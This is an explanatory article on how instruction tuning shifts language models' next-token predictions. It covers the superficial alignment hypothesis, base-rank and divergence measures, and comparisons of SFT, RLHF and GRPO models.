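# Instruction tuning as a small shift on stylistic tokens: what token-level comparisons of language models show

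## What does instruction tuning change, and why look at single tokens?

Instruction tuning is further training that turns a language model that only continues text into one that answers requests. A developer first trains a large neural network to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. The developer then trains the same network, for a much shorter time, on instructions paired with good responses, and often also on people's judgements of competing responses. This produces a tuned model, the kind used in chat assistants.

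The tuned model starts as a copy of the base model, so researchers can give both the same text and compare their predictions for the next word. These comparisons suggest that the two usually agree, and that many of their disagreements fall on words such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", which do more to organise a reply than to add information. Researchers draw different conclusions from this about how much of an assistant's ability comes from pretraining and whether a method that uses fewer resources could replace tuning.

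### Tokens and decoding

A language model reads and writes tokens, units that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For example, the phrase "Superman cartoon" is four tokens ("Super", "man", "cart" and "oon") in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), which compares base and tuned models token by token. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far.

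The question in that example is who created Superman, and the reply so far names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, followed by "two American comic book". For the next token, the base model gives "writers" a probability of 58.2 percent, "cre" (presumably the start of "creators") 16.4 percent, "artists" 13.2 percent, "authors" 6.0 percent and "fans" 4.6 percent. All other tokens share the remaining 2 percent or so.

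Decoding is the procedure that picks one token from such a list. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "writers", so the same prompt gives the same reply every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and would produce "artists" about once in eight draws. People often restrict the draw with a temperature setting or nucleus sampling. A temperature setting τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. With τ = 0.7, the chance of "writers" rises from 58 to about 74 percent. Nucleus sampling keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it needs to reach a chosen total probability. With a total of 90 percent and no change of temperature, it keeps the first four candidates and drops "fans".

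The chosen token then joins the text, and the model predicts again. The probability of a whole reply o₁, o₂, …, o_T to a query q is therefore a product of single-token probabilities:

P(o₁, …, o_T | q) = P(o₁ | q) × P(o₂ | q, o₁) × … × P(o_T | q, o₁, …, o_{T−1})

The prediction for each token depends on every token before it, so an opening word changes the context for all later predictions. This is one reason a difference at a single token may matter more than its small share of the reply suggests.

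### From continuing text to answering questions

A base model has learned what tends to come next in documents, where a question is not always followed by an answer. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that training text may contain lists of questions, in which case another question is a good continuation. In a well-known example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a prompt asked GPT-3, then the company's main language model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 produced more requests of the same type: explain gravity to a six-year-old, explain relativity, explain the big bang.

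Lin and colleagues list four things base models tend to do when given a question: repeat it, make up extra questions, add background to it, or answer it incoherently or unhelpfully. The last shows that a model may be able to answer the question even when its reply is poor.

A suitable prompt often gets a base model to answer questions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) puts three worked question-and-answer pairs before the test question, because base models do not reliably follow a bare instruction. Base models differ in how much help they need. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the Qwen2.5 base models answered every question without a template, while DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate in that condition, so the paper calls it "a nearly pure base model". The label "base" describes which training stages a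 developer has applied, but the pretraining text may still have included questions with answers. If a base model already answers like an assistant, comparing it with an instruction-tuned model will show less of a difference.

Tuning usually has one or two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect instructions with good responses and adjust the model's weights to make each response token more probable, given the instruction and the response tokens before it. This is the same next-token prediction task as in pretraining, but on different text.

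In preference training, people rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to predict those rankings, then use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards responses with higher predicted scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT first on demonstrations and then with RLHF.

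The papers on token-level change use "alignment" for both SFT and RLHF, which Lin and colleagues together call "alignment tuning". In this sense, an aligned model follows instructions as a helpful, polite and reasonably careful assistant would. Elsewhere, "alignment" refers more broadly to the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. A finding about alignment in the first sense does not apply to the second without further argument.

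### Discourse markers and stylistic tokens

Machine-learning papers often describe the tokens that tuning affects as discourse markers, a term from linguistics. In *Prelude to analysis*, Schiffrin (1987) defined these markers as "sequentially dependent elements which bracket units of talk". She analysed eleven: *oh*, *well*, *and*, *but*, *or*, *so*, *because*, *now*, *then*, *I mean* and *y'know*.

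Fraser (1999), in *What are discourse markers?*, proposed a definition that is easier to apply to written text. He defines a discourse marker as an expression, usually a conjunction, adverb or prepositional phrase, that signals how the segment it introduces relates to an earlier one. Examples are "so", "furthermore", "after all", and the "however" in "We left late. However, we arrived home on time." He describes the meaning of such words as procedural, because they help the reader relate one statement to another without adding to what either asserts. Without "however", the two sentences would still assert the same things, but the reader would have to work out the contrast alone.

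Linguists disagree about which expressions count as discourse markers. Fraser's criteria exclude four of Schiffrin's eleven (now, I mean, oh and y'know). They also exclude interjections, forms of address, and comments such as "frankly", which apply to the next statement but don't connect it to the previous one. Yet in a later chapter, *An introduction to discourse markers*, Fraser gives "frankly" and "well" as examples of discourse markers.

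"Stylistic token" is a much looser label. Lin and colleagues apply it to discourse markers and transitional words, but their examples also include:

- courtesies and greetings, such as "Thank", "Hello", "glad" and the "Great" of "Great question";
- tokens that lead into a list, such as "Here" (as in "Here are some"), "including" and the numeral "1";
- tokens of caution or refusal, such as "However", "Instead", "sorry" and "apolog";
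- "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", which opens a closing reminder.

Of these, only "However" and "Instead" are clear cases of discourse markers on Fraser's 1999 definition. "Hello" does not connect two segments of discourse, and "Rem" and "apolog" are not whole words. "Sorry" can begin a refusal, in which case it affects whether the user gets an answer, not just the style of the response. Lin and colleagues describe the group as tokens that may not be informative but help to structure a well-formed response. They give examples, but no test that another researcher could apply to a new token. Any claim that the changes are "mostly stylistic" therefore depends partly on a judgement about which tokens count as stylistic.

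### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The interest in style goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named in *LIMA* (short for "Less Is More for Alignment"). They proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining". In this view, alignment teaches the model what manner to respond in, or "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

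Pretraining text comes in many formats, including forum threads, news reports, exam papers and instruction manuals, and a base model can continue any of them. A helpful answer to a stranger's question is one of these formats. According to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues, tuning makes the model settle on that format, but the model already had the facts and skills in the answer. They did not say precisely what counts as knowledge, a capability or a format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) and other later work try to define these terms more precisely.

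Zhou and colleagues drew a testable corollary. If alignment is largely a matter of learning a style, then a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model. At the time, instruction-tuning datasets could run to millions of examples. The team assembled exactly 1,000, amounting to roughly 750,000 tokens:

| Source of the training examples | Number |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology forums | 200 |
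| Stack Exchange, other forums | 200 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts (stories and poems) | 150 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks | 50 |
| Prompts and answers by the researchers themselves | 200 |

They wanted varied prompts and uniform answers. They filtered out forum answers written in the first person and replaced the usual opening of wikiHow articles, "This article…", with "The following answer…". When they wrote answers themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it, and preliminary experiments indicated that this consistent format generally improved the model. They used this set to fine-tune LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), using only SFT.

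For the main test, the researchers collected responses to 300 prompts from LIMA and five other systems, as they stood in April 2023, and asked crowd workers to compare LIMA's response with each of the others. The workers judged LIMA's response better than or equal to GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, Claude's in 46 percent, Bard's in 58 percent, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model with RLHF, in 65 percent. These percentages include ties, so LIMA did not match GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a version of the same 65B model that the researchers had tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples. In a separate check of 50 LIMA responses, the researchers rated half as excellent and found that six failed to meet the request.

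Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. LIMA was tuned without any conversations, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns of live dialogue. A new version with 30 example dialogues in its training set failed in 1 of 46. Adding six training examples with explicit formatting requirements greatly improved LIMA's responses to requests for a particular structure, including a marketing plan, a type of document absent from the training set. When the team tuned a 7B model on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples, its quality scores stayed flat. Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for their hypothesis, but conceded that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak response.

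### Why success with little data is indirect evidence

A small dataset should be enough if tuning teaches only a format, but it might also be enough if a strong pretrained model can learn new skills quickly. Success with a small dataset therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. The six formatting examples, for instance, may have either uncovered an existing ability to follow a prescribed structure or taught the model to do so.

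Dataset size is also a poor measure of how much the model changed. LIMA's training made many passes through its 1,000 examples (the team chose the final version from between the fifth and tenth passes), and each pass could adjust the network's weights. Having only 1,000 examples therefore doesn't limit how far the next-token probabilities moved, or on which words.

The evaluations also don't separate content from presentation. Crowd workers compared finished replies, so their preferences reflect both. The problem is worse in the automatic scores for the 7B models, because the grader, GPT-3.5, was instructed to reserve the top mark for responses that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists to make the material easier to read. When those scores stop rising, we can't tell whether the model has stopped learning facts or has already mastered the layout.

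In 2023, Lin and colleagues objected that studies like LIMA support the hypothesis only indirectly, since they do not show where and when tuning changes a model's behaviour. They instead compared the tuned and base models at individual tokens within a reply. In the Superman example, after "two American comic book", the tuned model gives "artists" a probability of 48.4 percent and "writers" 45.4 percent, while the base model ranks "writers" first by a wide margin. This difference does not change who is credited with creating Superman. Repeating the comparison at every position in the reply would show where tuning had changed the choice of token and where the base model would have written the same one.

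## How is the change measured at each token?

Lin and colleagues compare a tuned model with its base model to find where tuning changed the choice of token. The tuned model first answers a question in full. The base model then predicts each token of that answer, given the question and the answer up to that point. If the base model also ranks the tuned model's token first, both models would pick that token under greedy decoding.

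### Replaying a reply through the base model

The project page for the paper, *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), gives the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose a base model and a tuned model made from it, such as Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat.
2. Give the tuned model a question q and let it answer by greedy decoding. Save the reply, o₁, o₂, …, o_T, and the tuned model's probabilities at every position.
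3. At each position t, give the base model the question and the reply so far, o₁ to o_{t−1}, and save its probabilities for the next token.
4. Compare the two sets of probabilities.

For the comparison, the researchers sort the vocabulary by the base model's probabilities and look up the tuned model's token, o_t, in that list. Its place is the base rank, η, which determines the class of the position:

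| Class | Base rank | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | The base model also ranks this token first |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | The base model ranks another token first but could still plausibly sample this one |
| Shifted | Above 3 | The base model would be unlikely to sample this token |

In the Superman example, the tuned model's "artists" comes third in the base model's list, behind "writers" and "cre", so the position is marginal.

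The tuned model writes the whole reply, and the base model only ranks candidates for each next token. Even when the base model ranks a different token first, the tuned model's token is added to the context for the next position. The comparison therefore shows which token the base model would choose given the reply so far. It doesn't show what the base model would have written alone, because one early difference could have led to a completely different reply.

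Later papers have reused these classes with the same cut-off at rank 3. They include *ADEPT* (2025), which studies continued pretraining on new material, and *The Imitation Game* (2026), which compares SFT with a form of reinforcement learning. Any bias in the original definitions therefore carries over to their results.

### Rank, probability and divergence

In the formulas below, x_t stands for the question plus the reply before position t, and v for any token in the vocabulary. The base rank is one more than the number of tokens that the base model finds more probable than o_t:

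η_t = 1 + |{v : P_base(v | x_t) > P_base(o_t | x_t)}|

*Think Outside the Policy* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The conversion keeps the tokens in the same order, so their ranks are the same either way.

The base probability, P_base(o_t | x_t), is the probability that the base model gives to the tuned model's token. It is 0.132 for "artists". Both measures concern a single token and don't compare the two models' probabilities across the rest of the vocabulary.

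Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under P to its probability under Q, multiplied by its probability under P. The sum is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL(P ‖ Q) and KL(Q ‖ P) usually differ. Lin and colleagues plot KL divergence alongside base rank and base probability, but they don't state which order they used.

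Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes that ambiguity by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), of Alibaba's Qwen Pilot team, use JS as their main measure in *Sparse but Critical*, a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. They give three reasons for choosing JS over KL. JS is symmetric, so nobody has to choose a direction. It never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. And it stays finite when one distribution gives zero probability to a token that the other allows, whereas KL may be infinite. Such zeros are common because researchers often lack the memory to store probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and because nucleus sampling sets the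 probability of every excluded token to zero.

KL has an advantage of its own, which Meng and colleagues set out in an appendix. If the replies are samples from the tuned model, the token-level values add up to the divergence between the two models' distributions over complete replies:

KL(tuned replies ‖ base replies) = Σ_t E[KL(P_tuned(· | x_t) ‖ P_base(· | x_t))]

Here E is the average over replies that the tuned model samples. JS has no equally simple sum, because the exact version needs weights that change with the reply so far. The KL formula also doesn't hold for greedy replies, so averaging over those, as Lin and colleagues do in their plot, measures something narrower.

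Entropy describes one distribution at a time:

H(P) = −Σ_v P(v) log P(v)

Entropy is zero when a model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. The base model's entropy shows how uncertain that model was at a position where a change occurred, but it can't show whether tuning changed anything. *Nudging* (2024) uses a simpler indicator of this uncertainty, the probability of the base model's first-ranked token.

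### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a reply is about to begin and that only four tokens are possible. These probabilities are invented:

| Token | Tuned model | Base model | Contribution to KL(tuned ‖ base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.218 |
| The | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.161 |
| It | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.090 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.055 |

The tuned model writes "Thank", which the base model ranks last of the four. Its base rank is therefore 4, its base probability is 0.05, and the position is shifted.

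KL(tuned ‖ base) is about 1.91 nats. The main contribution comes from "Thank", which has probability 0.80 under the tuned model, sixteen times its probability under the base model (0.80 × log 16 ≈ 2.22). KL(base ‖ tuned) is about 1.37 nats, so an unlabelled KL value could differ considerably depending on the direction used.

For JS, the averaged distribution M gives "Thank" 0.425, "The" 0.30, "It" 0.175 and "A" 0.10. The divergence from M is about 0.30 for the tuned model and 0.37 for the base model. Their average, JS, is about 0.33, roughly half its maximum. In this example, tuning also makes the prediction more certain, lowering the entropy from 1.14 nats to 0.71.

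Nucleus sampling with a 70 percent threshold would leave only "Thank" for the tuned model and only "The" and "It" for the base model. With no token in common, JS would rise to its maximum of 0.69 and KL would be infinite in both directions.

### The same rank can go with a large or a negligible change

Base rank depends only on the order of the tokens' probabilities, so it is the same for a narrow lead and an overwhelming one. Four more invented cases show how poorly the classes can match the divergences. The first three cases have two possible tokens, and the tuned model's choice is listed first in each pair. The last has ten possible tokens. For that case, the table gives the probability of the chosen token, and the other nine share the rest equally.

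| Tuned model | Base model | Base rank | Class | KL(tuned ‖ base) | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 2 | Marginal | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.30 / 0.70 | 2 | Marginal | 1.14 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 1 | Unshifted | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 0.11 (one of ten) | 0.09 (one of ten) | 10 | Shifted | 0.002 | 0.0006 |

The two marginal cases differ in KL by a factor of about 1,400. In one, the top two tokens are nearly tied in both models, and tuning slightly reversed their order. In the other, tuning raised a token's probability from 30% to nearly 100%. The unshifted position also has a large divergence, because tuning made a token that was already slightly ahead much more likely than the others. The distribution at the shifted position hardly changed, since ten tokens were almost equally likely and a difference of two percentage points moved one of them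 from last place to first.

Real models also show large divergences at positions where the trained model's top token already ranked near the top in the base model. Meng and colleagues examined positions where the JS divergence between a base model and its RLVR version exceeded 0.1. They tested two RLVR versions of Qwen2.5-32B, trained with the DAPO and SimpleRL recipes, on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. At about 30 percent of these positions, the trained model's top token was already the base model's top token. It was among the base model's top three at over 80 percent of the positions for DAPO and over 90 percent for SimpleRL. A count of shifted positions would therefore have missed most of the positions where the probabilities changed substantially. The study covers reasoning models, so the proportions may differ for chat models, but the classes can miss large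 probability changes in both.

The real "artists" position is between the extremes. The tuned model barely prefers "artists" to "writers". But the four candidates in both models' published lists alone contribute about 0.44 nats to KL(tuned ‖ base), mostly because tuning made "artists" much more probable.

Rank is still useful. Under greedy decoding, a model always outputs its first-ranked token, so a base rank of 1 means that the base and tuned models choose the same token at that position. Divergence better measures how much the prediction changed, and it matters more when people sample.

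### Whose text the models read

Lin and colleagues replay the tuned model's reply, and Meng and colleagues replay the RLVR model's text. Meng and colleagues explain that this shows how the base model would have to adapt to imitate the trained one. Replaying the trained model's text probably lowers the count of shifted positions, because the earlier words already establish the assistant's style in the context. Lin and colleagues observe that a base model can answer fluently after the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

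Replaying the base model's own text would raise different problems. The base model might repeat the question or generate new ones, and the tuned model would then have to continue a reply it would never have started. The two models could disagree more often as a result, but the tuned model might also continue the pattern and agree. Reasoning alone can't determine which would happen, and Lin and colleagues did not run the comparison.

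The choice of text also affects comparisons between tuned models. If each model generates its own replies, a difference in the number of shifted positions could come from the models or from the text of those replies. Meng and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their comparison with SFT, where the base model may look more uncertain partly because it is given text unlike its own. When they tracked one model through training, they avoided the problem by running the final version's replies through all the earlier versions.

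### The prompt given to each model

The formulas use the same x_t for both models, which Lin and colleagues explain in an appendix is a simplification. The tuned model receives its official chat template, with markers around the user's instruction and, for Llama-2-chat, a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer), while the base model receives a plain layout with the headings "Query" and "Answer". The measured change therefore reflects the combined effect of different weights and different prompts.

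A plain template can raise the count if it doesn't make clear to the base model that an answer should follow. A template with sample answers in an assistant's style would probably lower it, because the samples show the base model the format. The size of the effect may vary, since base models differ in how much help they need to produce an answer.

The system prompt may also affect which tokens shift. Llama-2-chat's system prompt includes instructions to give safe, respectful and socially unbiased answers, which the base model isn't given. Some of the extra warnings in the tuned model's replies could therefore come from those instructions and not from the changed weights. Lin and colleagues note, when describing their evaluation, that system prompts may incline tuned models towards safety concerns. But they did not repeat the token comparison with other templates, so their work doesn't show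 how large this effect is.

Running each model with each prompt would better separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt. Giving both models the same prompt wouldn't fully solve the problem, because chat markers may suit a base model poorly and the plain layout may not suit the tuned one.

### Greedy or sampled replies

Sampling tends to inflate a count of shifted positions based on rank. With greedy decoding, two identical models would always produce a base rank of 1. Now suppose that both models have the same probabilities and that the top three tokens share 85 percent of the total. Unrestricted sampling would draw a lower-ranked token 15 percent of the time, and the rule would class those positions as shifted even though tuning had changed nothing.

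Sampling can also make a position count as unshifted when greedy decoding would not. In the Superman reply, the tuned model would sample "writers" almost as often as "artists", and the position would be unshifted whenever it sampled "writers". Greedy decoding always picks "artists". KL and JS avoid this problem because they compare the full distributions, whichever token the model draws, though the draw still affects the context for later positions.

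Meng and colleagues tested part of this. They normally used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 70 percent and computed JS divergence on the truncated distributions. Truncation might raise or lower the divergence. In the "Thank" example, it doubles it. But if the two models gave the same token probabilities of 95 and 72 percent, only that token would remain in both distributions, and the divergence would fall to zero.

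They repeated the sampling with totals of 80 and 90 percent for the DAPO model, and separately recomputed JS from estimates of the full distributions for both RLVR models. In every case, most positions still had a divergence near zero, which is good evidence that truncation did not create the pattern in these models. But the tests used JS on mathematics problems, so they don't show how much sampling would change a count of shifted tokens in chat replies.

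### The cut-off at rank 3

The choice of rank 3 as the boundary is not derived from theory. Huang and colleagues use a small threshold k and give 3 as an example. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) applies a stricter rule, under which a reasoning model and a smaller model agree only if the smaller one would greedily choose the same token.

In Lin and colleagues' comparison of Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat, 7.8 percent of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, and 22.3 percent ranked below first. Counting marginal positions, where the token ranks second or third, therefore almost triples the share of positions that tuning "changed". A researcher who wants to know whether greedy decoding would give a different token needs the larger figure.

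The same rank can also correspond to very different probabilities. If the base model gives its top token 99 percent, the third-ranked token has at most half a percent, so it is wrong to call it likely. If the probability is spread evenly over ten tokens, the tenth is about as likely as the first. A fixed rank cut-off therefore tends to understate change where the base model strongly favours one token and overstate it where many continuations are acceptable. This follows from the definition, but only data can show how often each situation arises.

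Measuring the change by divergence instead of rank still requires a cut-off. Meng and colleagues treat a JS value above 0.1 as high in most of their analysis, but when they swap tokens between models they use thresholds from 0.002 to 0.1, depending on the model and the problems. They also report the whole distribution of values, which makes the results less dependent on a single cut-off.

Which tokens look typical of the change also depends on how words are sized in a word cloud. *ADEPT* sizes them by the token's rank in the base model divided by its rank in the tuned model. For greedy text, the tuned model's rank is always 1, so the ratio equals the base rank. Meng and colleagues size words by frequency. A token that jumps from 500th place to first only once would be prominent when sized by the ratio but almost invisible when sized by frequency.

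### Tokens, words and reply length

A tuned model normally keeps its base model's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, so the two probability lists cover the same tokens. The number of positions in a reply also depends on the tokeniser. In the Superman reply, "Siegel" is two tokens, "Sie" and "gel", and so is "Shuster". After "Jerry Sie", both models should give "gel" a probability close to 1. Because the models agree so easily on such word endings, the share of shifted positions is lower than it would be if whole words were counted. Similarly, "apolog" can be a real change, but the letters that complete the word follow almost automatically.

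Other features of tokenisation would raise the count. Many tokenisers have separate tokens for a word with and without a preceding space or a capital letter. If the base model predicts one form and the tuned model another, the position may count as shifted although the word is the same. This is most likely at the start of a reply, where the two templates end differently. Including the special token that ends a chat reply would also add a shifted position to almost every reply, because a base model is unlikely to predict that token after a plain template. These effects are all inferred from how tokenisers work, and together they could raise or lower the count.

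Reply length also affects the average. Suppose one reply has 4 shifted positions out of 20 and another has 6 out of 180. Pooling all the tokens gives 5 percent, but averaging the two replies' percentages gives about 12 percent, because long replies count for more in the pooled figure. If changes cluster near the beginning of a reply, a model that writes longer replies will also seem to have changed less.

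Reply length also matters when researchers plot the change along a reply. At the 300th token, a plot by absolute position includes only replies at least that long, which may answer different kinds of question than shorter ones do. Huang and colleagues warn that absolute positions can therefore mislead, so they divide every reply into 100 equal stretches. This compares beginnings with beginnings and endings with endings, but it merges the first few tokens of a long reply, where a greeting would appear.

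## Which tokens change, how many, and in which models?

When given replies written by its chat version, Llama-2-7b ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7 percent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 percent. Lin and colleagues averaged these figures over replies to 1,000 prompts from just-eval-instruct, a test set they had assembled from existing collections. Of these prompts, 800 are ordinary requests, such as factual questions, coding tasks and creative writing, and 200 come from two collections designed to provoke harmful replies.

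By subtraction, 14.5 percent of positions are marginal and 7.8 percent are shifted. In the same paper's evaluation, the chat model's replies averaged 247 words. Even if every word were a single token, such a reply would have about 55 positions where greedy decoding from the base model would give a different token, including about 19 shifted positions. The affected share, which Lin and colleagues call "a very small fraction", amounts to nearly one shifted token per sentence.

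### What the Chihuahua example shows

One of the replies answers a question with "Chihuahua" and adds the breed's weight and length. Lin and colleagues point out that the answer and most of these details are at unshifted positions, where the base model would have chosen the same tokens. They conclude that the knowledge in the reply comes from pretraining and a suitable opening is enough to bring it out.

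The example is good evidence that tuning didn't have to teach the model this fact, but it doesn't show that the base model would have reached the answer on its own. The comparison also measures only whether the two models agree, so if both had preferred the same wrong breed, that position would still have counted as unshifted.

### Three pairs of 7B models

Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two more pairs. All three have about 7 billion parameters:

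| Base model | Tuned model | Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Llama-2-Chat | SFT and RLHF |
| Llama-2 | Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | SFT |
| Mistral | Mistral-Instruct | SFT |

They report that 5 to 7 percent of tokens shifted in these pairs. Their average for Llama-2-7b and its chat version implies a slightly higher share, 7.8 percent, and they don't explain the difference. Their conclusion gives a range of 5 to 8 percent, which covers both. The shares are similar with and without RLHF, so there is no sign here that RLHF greatly increases the number of shifted tokens.

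The three pairs also shared frequently shifted tokens, including "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To". Lin and colleagues took this as a sign that their findings generalise. The agreement is useful evidence, but two of the pairs have the same base model, and all three are small models from 2023. The tuning data may also overlap in style. The paper notes that instruction data often comes from proprietary chat models, so separately tuned models may have picked up the same phrases from a common source.

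### What the frequently shifted tokens do

Most of the paper's examples fall into four groups by their function in a reply. The words in brackets show how the phrase continues.

| Function | Frequently shifted tokens |
|---|---|
| Greeting or courtesy | Thank, Hello, Great (question), Of (course), Please, glad |
| Opening a list | Here (are some), including, 1 |
| Contrast, caution or refusal | However, Instead, cannot, sorry, must (point out), apolog |
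| Closing reminder | Rem (the start of "Remember") |

Lin and colleagues add that tuned models often end by encouraging the user to ask more questions, but they don't link this to a single token. They also don't say what "To" does, which could begin a set of instructions ("To reset the device, …") or appear in many other sentences.

These tokens have different effects on the user. Without "Thank", the reply is a little less polite but contains the same information. "Here" and "1" commit the model to a list, so it may offer several options instead of the one it would have given in a paragraph.

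A token's function isn't always clear from the token alone. "However" can contrast two facts about solar power or come between an expression of sympathy and a refusal. Lin and colleagues list it among the tokens that keep replies safe, although it is also a standard discourse marker. Anyone sorting the shifted tokens by function would have to read the surrounding sentences.

The choice of prompts also affects the list. A fifth of the prompts were meant to provoke harmful replies, so "cannot", "sorry" and "apolog" had many more chances to appear than in everyday use. Recipe requests and homework questions would probably produce fewer refusals and more list openers. The overall percentage could change too, because a base model might begin a different kind of reply where the tuned model refuses.

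### Frequent words are not a count of stylistic changes

Lin and colleagues claim in their abstract that "most distribution shifts occur with stylistic tokens". They support this by showing frequently shifted words and discussing examples. They don't report how many of the shifted positions hold greetings, list openers, contrasts, reminders or anything else.

A list of the most frequent shifted words can be misleading, because stylistic tokens recur across topics and content words mostly don't. "However" can appear in a reply about tax, dogs or medieval history, while "Chihuahua" may appear in only one reply out of a thousand. Even if most shifted positions held content words, each of those words could be too rare to make the list.

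Suppose that a set of replies has 100,000 positions, of which 7,800 are shifted, and that someone has labelled every token. These numbers are invented:

| Type of token | Positions | Shifted positions | Share of the type that shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylistic | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30.0% |
| All other tokens | 90,000 | 4,800 | 5.3% |

In this case, a stylistic token is more than five times as likely to shift as any other token, but 62 percent of the shifted positions are not stylistic. If the 3,000 stylistic shifts involve only 30 different tokens, each of those tokens shifts 100 times on average. If the other 4,800 shifts are spread over 3,000 different tokens, each shifts 1.6 times on average. The most frequently shifted tokens would then be almost entirely stylistic, even though most of the shifts were not.

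The length of the replies is another reason for caution. In a reply with 19 shifted positions, a few might be for a greeting, the start of a list, a "However" and a closing reminder. The published examples don't show whether the rest are other discourse markers or changes in vocabulary, facts or the order of points.

On their project page, Lin and colleagues go further and put stylistic tokens at about 5 to 8 percent of positions. That is the range for all shifted positions, so the figure is right only if every shifted token is stylistic and every stylistic token is shifted, and neither is likely. Once a reply has begun a numbered list, for example, the base model can easily predict stylistic tokens such as the "2" and "3" that follow.

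The evidence supports the claim that certain stylistic tokens shift often in several models, but it does not show that most shifts are stylistic. To show that, researchers would need to label every shifted token, or a random sample, by a rule fixed in advance. They would also need to label unshifted tokens to find out whether stylistic tokens are more likely to shift than others.

### The difference shrinks along a chat reply

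Lin and colleagues also plotted three measures against position in the reply, averaged over the 1,000 examples. KL divergence fell as the reply went on. The base model's probability for the tuned model's token rose to nearly 1 by the end. The average base rank was below 5 soon after the fifth token.

They infer from the last result that the tuned model's token is usually in the base model's top five. The 92.2 percent within the top three is more direct evidence of this, since an average can't prove it alone. The average does show that extreme disagreements are rare. If the base model ranked the chosen token first in 999 replies and 5,001st in one, the average would already be 6.

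The team concludes that tuning matters more for early tokens than for later ones. One plausible reason is that the base model predicts each token from the tuned model's preceding text, so it can continue in the assistant's style once the opening has set it.

Text also tends to become easier to predict as context accumulates, for both tuned and base models. By the end of a reply, the context includes the topic, the names and the layout. Suppose the tuned model gives its chosen token a probability of 0.8 near the start and 0.97 near the end, while the base model's figures are 0.4 and 0.95. Part of the base model's rise would come from the text becoming more predictable for both models. Plotting the two models' probabilities side by side would help show how large that part is.

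Changes near the end of a reply are also hard to see in the average. "Remember" and invitations to ask more questions usually appear there, but replies end at different positions. At any given position, most replies have not reached their closing lines, so these shifts barely affect the curve.

### Similar percentages with different words

Later researchers have applied the same rank classes to models trained for reasoning. *The Imitation Game* compares SFT with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of RLVR. The team converted programming-contest problems into exam-style questions in ordinary language and ran the programs to check the solution steps. They had about 114,000 worked solutions for SFT and 10,000 questions for GRPO.

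In GRPO, the model writes several replies to the same question, eight in this case, and a program gives each a reward R of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. As Huang and colleagues set out, each reply then gets a score relative to its group:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight replies are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct replies score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the correct replies more probable and those of the incorrect ones less probable. If all eight replies are correct, or all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

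On reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, the team found that SFT had shifted far more tokens than GRPO:

| Comparison | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: Llama-2-7b and its chat version | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| *The Imitation Game*: before and after SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| *The Imitation Game*: before and after GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

In a reply of 1,000 tokens, that is about 55 shifted positions after SFT and 2 after GRPO.

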